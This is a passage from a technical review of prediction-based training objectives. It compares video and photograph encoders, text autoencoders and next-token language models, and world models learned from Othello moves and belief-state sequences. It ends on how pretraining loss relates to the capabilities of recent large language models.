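The direction of time also seems to matter little for pixel-based models. In *ARVideo*, Ren and colleagues trained a model to predict groups of patches sequentially, in a random order through space and time, so some targets came earlier in the video than their context. It reached 81.2% on Kinetics-400 and 70.9% on Something-Something, about the same as VideoMAE, which predicts all masked patches at once. Toto, which always predicts forward in time, scored lower, but it also differs in tokenizer, resolution and architecture.

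Large video generators don't settle the question either. Many of them denoise all the frames of a clip together, so their target includes the earlier frames as well as the later ones.

### Video or photographs?

If learning from changes over time is important, models trained on video should have better features than models trained on separate photographs. The strongest photograph models are Meta's DINO family, which learn, without labels, to produce similar representations for altered copies of the same photograph. Mur-Labadia and colleagues compare the video model V-JEPA 2.1, which has two billion weights, with DINOv3, which has seven billion.

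| Test | V-JEPA 2.1 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Something, actions defined by movement (%) | 77.7 | 70.1 |
| Kinetics-400, everyday activities (%) | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| ImageNet, objects in photographs (%) | 85.5 | 88.4 |
| Labelling parts of a photograph (ADE20K) | 47.9 | 55.9 |
| Depth from one photograph (error, lower is better) | 0.307 | 0.309 |
| Following objects through a video (DAVIS) | 69.0 | 71.1 |
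| Which object a person will touch next, how and when (Ego4D) | 7.71 | 5.68 |

The video model does clearly better where the answer depends on movement or timing. In the last test, most of its lead comes from the action and the time of contact, while DINOv3, the photograph model, is better at naming the object. DINOv3 also matches or beats the video model where a single frame is enough, and it is better at tracking objects, a task we might have expected to favour video.

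The comparison between DINO and V-JEPA is poorly controlled. DINO processes a video frame by frame, so the probe has to infer motion from separate frame representations, while V-JEPA's encoder combines frames from the start. Part of V-JEPA's lead on Something-Something may therefore come from its architecture. Something-Something also supplied 17% of the video samples used to train V-JEPA 2.1, and DINOv3's action scores come from a different probe.

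The amount of training also differs. According to *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025), DINOv2 trained for 625,000 steps and the first V-JEPA for 90,000. Both used 3,072 examples per step, so DINOv2 processed about 1.9 billion photographs and V-JEPA about 276 million clips.

Earlier studies had mixed results too. *Self-supervised video pretraining yields robust and more human-aligned visual representations* (2022) compared models on tracking objects in DAVIS videos. Its video-trained model, VITO, scored 65.5 on how well predicted and true outlines overlapped, and the best photograph-trained model scored 63.8. But other video-trained models ranged from 41.9 to 65.3, so the method and choice of data mattered far more than whether a model trained on video or photographs.

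A controlled test would train the same encoder with the same loss on the same frames, once as video and once as separate images. Brucklacher and colleagues did this on a small scale and found that continuity between frames was essential but their order made no difference. None of the large models has been tested this way.

V-JEPA 2.1 was also trained on both photographs and video, with 2,304 photographs and 128 clips of 16 frames in each training step. When Mur-Labadia and colleagues replaced a million photographs with the 142 million collected for DINOv2, and changed the mix of videos at the same time, the model improved on every test. Its score on Something-Something rose from 72.1% to 72.6%.

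## Evidence from text and other symbol sequences

The large video models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of the training target. Text allows closer comparisons, because researchers in the 2010s trained the same small network on several targets. With artificial sequences, such as the moves of a board game, researchers also know the hidden state behind every symbol and can look for it inside the network.

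### Next-token prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the average of

$$-\ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t})$$

over all positions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.2 after "I really like", the loss at that position is 1.61. The exponential of the average loss is called the perplexity. Here it is 5, because the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

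Copying the current token almost always fails in text, because English rarely repeats a word immediately. In slow video, by contrast, predicting that the next frame will match the last one is a baseline that is hard to beat. But copying a word from further back in a text is often right. Suppose a rare surname appears in the first paragraph of an article, and the second paragraph begins with "Professor" and that surname. A model that doesn't use the first paragraph might give the surname a probability of 1 in 50,000, a loss of 15.6 bits, while a model that uses it might give a probability of one half, a loss of 1 bit.

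This kind of copying is part of what the loss rewards. The network has to select which earlier token to copy, for instance by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and outputting the token that followed it. Researchers at Anthropic found parts of transformers that do this and named them induction heads. An autoencoder doesn't need such a rule, because its target is always the token it has just received.

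Next-token prediction is also a form of compression. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store if the decoder has the same model, so a lower loss means a shorter file. The file and the model together reproduce the text exactly, as an autoencoder would, but the file contains only what the model failed to predict.

### Autoencoders and language models compared

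In the best-known early comparison, neither target proved better. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, used an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to keep in its memory and what to discard. They trained one copy to predict the next word and another, the sequence autoencoder, to read a whole document into its memory and then output it again. They used the weights from each to initialise a classifier, then trained all the weights further on labelled examples. The table shows the classifier's error in percent.

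| Test | No pretraining | Next-step prediction | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a film review (IMDB) | 13.5 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Opinion of a one-sentence review (Rotten Tomatoes) | 20.3 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| Topic of an email (20 Newsgroups) | 18.0 | 15.3 | 15.6 |
| Category of an encyclopedia entry, read letter by letter (DBpedia) | 13.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Object in a small photograph, read row by row (CIFAR-10) | 26.0 | 18.0 | 25.1 |

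Dai and Le's table gives an error of 7.6% for next-word prediction on IMDB, but their text gives 9.0%, which would make the autoencoder's lead larger. They suggest that a language model's memory may hold only what helps predict the next few words, whereas the opinion in a review depends on the whole review. Srivastava's autoencoder had the same advantage when it had to reproduce a whole clip.

The autoencoder also couldn't copy its input easily, because a whole IMDB review, 241 words on average, had to pass through a memory of 1,024 units. Without pretraining, these networks were unstable on long documents, and Dai and Le suspect that the autoencoder helped because it had already learned to memorise its input. Its advantage may therefore be due more to the difficulty of training recurrent networks in 2015 than to the quality of the representation.

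In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained LSTMs of similar size on news text and then froze them, which tests the representation better. They then trained a small classifier to label each word from the network's activity at that word. One test used parts of speech, and the other used supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. A supertag might, for example, mark a verb that needs an object to its right.

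The table shows the percentage of labels predicted correctly from the first hidden layer of networks without attention. The translation network learned from 5 million sentences and the other trained networks from 63 million.

| Training target | Part of speech | Supertag | Supertag, with 1% of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word and previous word | 96.7 | 93.0 | 83.9 |
| Next word only | 95.4 | 84.5 | 76.2 |
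| Neighbouring sentence | 95.6 | 90.3 | 78.4 |
| German translation | 95.8 | 91.2 | 80.7 |
| The same sentence (autoencoder) | 91.7 | 83.1 | 68.6 |
| None (random weights) | 93.7 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Each word's most frequent label (no network) | 89.9 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

The autoencoder is a clear example of a network that copies well but learns little. It reproduced sentences almost perfectly, with a perplexity of 1.1, yet its representation was worse than an untrained network's when all the labels were available. Its supertag score was slightly lower after 63 million training sentences (83.1%) than after one million (84.0%).

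The best language model in the table combines a network that reads forwards with one that reads backwards. Much of its lead comes from seeing the words on both sides, because a supertag often depends on what comes next. The forward-only model is the fairer test of future prediction. It did better than the bidirectional autoencoder, but when all the labels were used, it did worse on supertags than the untrained network, because that network also read in both directions.

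Zhang and Bowman also trained classifiers to identify a word's neighbours from a network's activity at that word. The classifiers did better with the untrained network than with any trained one, so training had replaced some information about which words were nearby with information about their grammatical roles. They note that the language models had an advantage in the tagging tests because their training loss also applies to each word separately.

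Within a few years, prediction had become the standard way to pretrain networks on text. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) initialized a network's encoder and decoder with the weights of two language models. In 2019, Google researchers compared training targets for their T5 model and got better results from filling in removed words than from predicting a continuation. Today's large language models mostly predict the next token, partly because the same network can then write text. Their success shows that prediction works at a very large scale, but it is weaker evidence that prediction beats reconstruction, since nobody seems to have trained a plain autoencoder of that size for comparison.

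### A board inside a network trained on moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. A new disc flips every line of the opponent's discs that it encloses, so one move can change the colour of discs far from where it lands. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "D3, C5, F6", without giving it the board or the rules.

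Each square can be played only once, so copying the last move is always wrong. A program generated the main data set of 20 million games by choosing each move at random from the legal ones. If eight moves are legal, the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/8, and the lowest possible loss is 3 bits. To reach that loss, the network has to identify the legal moves, which depend on the colour of every disc.

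The trained network's first choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memory of particular games can't explain this. The researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, trained a new network without any games that began with it, and tested the network on those games. It made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

They then trained a probe with one hidden layer to tell from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. It misclassified 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26.2% for a probe on an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20%.

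A probe can find information that the network does not use, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's activity until the probe gave a different colour for one disc, then let the network finish its calculation. The predicted moves changed to those legal on the altered board, even for boards that cannot occur in a real game. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position after the change, compared with 2.68 when the activity was left alone.

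*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $s$ be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when the product $ms$ is 1, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $s$ equals their product. Linear probes trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's were almost always right. A linear probe can therefore fail because the experimenter picked the wrong latent variable.

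*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiments to several other language models and found that they also learned the layout of the board. But being able to read the board from a network does not imply that the network applies the rules as a person would. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites an analysis that found the Othello network's model of the game to be fragmented, and warns that probes can wrongly suggest that a network's internal model is sound. It proposes searching for legal sequences that lead a network to predict an illegal move. One such sequence shows that the network has not learned the rules exactly, even if it rarely makes mistakes on ordinary games.

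### Belief states in transformers

The moves of an Othello game determine the board, but in most sequences the past leaves the hidden state uncertain. An ideal predictor then keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, tested whether transformers learn to do this.

They generated sequences of three symbols from a process with three hidden states. A belief about the hidden state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each symbol has a fixed rule for moving the point, and each of the three rules maps the whole triangle into a smaller region. Applying the rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller distorted copies of itself. Nothing in the symbols resembles this pattern, and we can calculate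 it exactly before training the network.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from its residual stream (the running activity that each layer reads and adds to) to the correct beliefs. The map's output closely resembled the predicted fractal, and the match was closer when prediction loss was lower.

The probability of each next symbol is a weighted sum of the three beliefs, and in this example the beliefs can be calculated from those probabilities. Any network that outputs the correct probabilities must therefore contain the beliefs in some form just before its output, which makes this example less surprising. Shai and colleagues also used a process in which the next-symbol probabilities do not determine the beliefs. In this process, which Elman had used in 1990, two random bits are followed by a third that shows whether they differ.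 The next bit is random both at the start of a triple and after its first bit, so the beliefs at these two points give the same prediction for the next bit, but different predictions for the one after it once that bit is known.

The network did not need its last layer to separate beliefs that differ only about the more distant future, and that layer did not represent the full geometry. The full geometry appeared when the linear map was fitted to all the layers together. This is stronger evidence that one-step prediction can teach a network about the more distant future, because the transformer could have recomputed its position from the earlier bits each time. Later work by members of the same group studied how attention, which reads all earlier tokens at once, approximates an update that the theory defines one token at a time. All of these processes have only a few hidden states, so the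 results provide little evidence about what large models represent when they read ordinary text.

### Accurate predictors without a coherent map

A network can also predict well with a poor model of what generates the data. In Connect Four, players drop discs into any of seven columns that is not yet full. A network that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 would almost never predict an illegal move early in the game, even though it does not represent where any disc is.

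Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, designed two tests that such a network would fail, for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the compression test, two different histories lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same street corner with the same destination. The network should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the histories lead to different states, and some continuations are possible after one but not the other. The network should accept these continuations only after the history that allows them. The tests measure whether a network merges histories in this way, which Gornet's theorem assumed.

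Researchers trained transformers on New York taxi journeys written as sequences of turns. The networks almost always gave valid directions but did badly on the new tests, and the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the outputs contained streets that do not exist. The errors mattered in practice, because the directions often became invalid when the researchers forced the taxi to detour.

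In Vafa and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on random sequences tended to have more coherent models than those trained on purposeful ones, such as championship games of Othello. Random moves lead to many more situations and do not depend on a player's plan, a property that also helped Recanatesi's wandering agent. Vafa's networks may therefore have lacked a coherent map because they saw too narrow a sample of the world, not because next-token prediction cannot produce one.

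The tests also need a rule for when a network "accepts" a continuation, since a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticises the tests for relying on a sensitive threshold. A low threshold would accept absurd turns, and a high one would reject legal turns that drivers rarely make. Even so, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a position paper on models for robots, supports the broader warning. It argues that good next-step prediction can be a misleading sign that a model has learned the right states.

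In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues asked the same question about physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted new ones very accurately. They then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces acting on the planets. The law that best described its force predictions was not Newton's law of gravity and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

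A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a ball on a spring completes one swing in six frames, so that its successive positions are 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1 and then 2 again. The rule

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - x_{t-1}$$

predicts every position exactly and contains no force, mass or stiffness. It fails as soon as someone attaches a different spring. If the data always contain the same spring, the loss can't tell this rule from Newton's laws.

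The network was trained to predict positions, not forces, and a compact rule for positions is a real regularity. Astronomers predicted orbits well before Newton. But accuracy on familiar data is not enough reason to rely on a trained network to discover the law or to predict what happens after the world changes.

### Does better prediction make a more useful model?

Companies train large language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

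Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the strongest case for prediction in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. OpenAI published the loss of its pretrained models, before any later training, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data.

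METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year, then by about 14% a year.

These numbers are hard to compare across models. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer tokens to predict, but each is harder. If the total loss on a passage is 300 bits, the loss per token is 2.3 bits with 130 tokens and 2.7 with 110, although the prediction is equally good. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for its change of tokenizer after GPT-4, and notes that the company used only a small amount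 of held-out data.

The same article observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models improved greatly in that time, so most of OpenAI's progress must have come from later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point. Loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

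| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3, but not GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, to reason at length before they answer. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, which fits Pachocki's argument. But o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o even though their losses are the same. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

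Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of open-weight models' progress happens without better prediction. The analysis covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and corrects for their different tokenizers. A linear formula based on the pretrained model's loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in a general index of ability. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is about 52% of the overall rate of improvement among the best open-weight models (plausible range 35% to 75%).

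Roughly the other half of the progress came with better prediction, although a formula fitted to 19 models can't prove that the lower loss caused it. Better pretraining may also make later training more effective, in which case the two contributions do not simply add up. Ivanov measured the loss on web pages, code and other text and got almost the same result each time, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's figures only reflect a growing share of code in the training data.

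The link is loose partly because the loss is an average over all tokens, few of which matter for any given task. Suppose a worked solution has 1,000 tokens and a model learns to give the decisive one a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.01. The average loss falls by $\ln(90)/1000 \approx 0.0045$, about a fifth of a year's progress at the old rate, though the model can now solve a problem that it couldn't before. Becoming slightly better at predicting commas can lower the loss by the same amount. Ivanov's extreme example in the other direction is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be very capable.

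Measures of ability have not followed the loss closely over time either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because reasoning models brought a single jump in performance and then a trend two to three times as steep. When the loss began to fall faster in 2026, two broad indices of ability showed no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's proposed explanation, that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens. The loss is computed one token at a time on text that someone else has written, so it does not measure how well a model uses a long chain of its own tokens.
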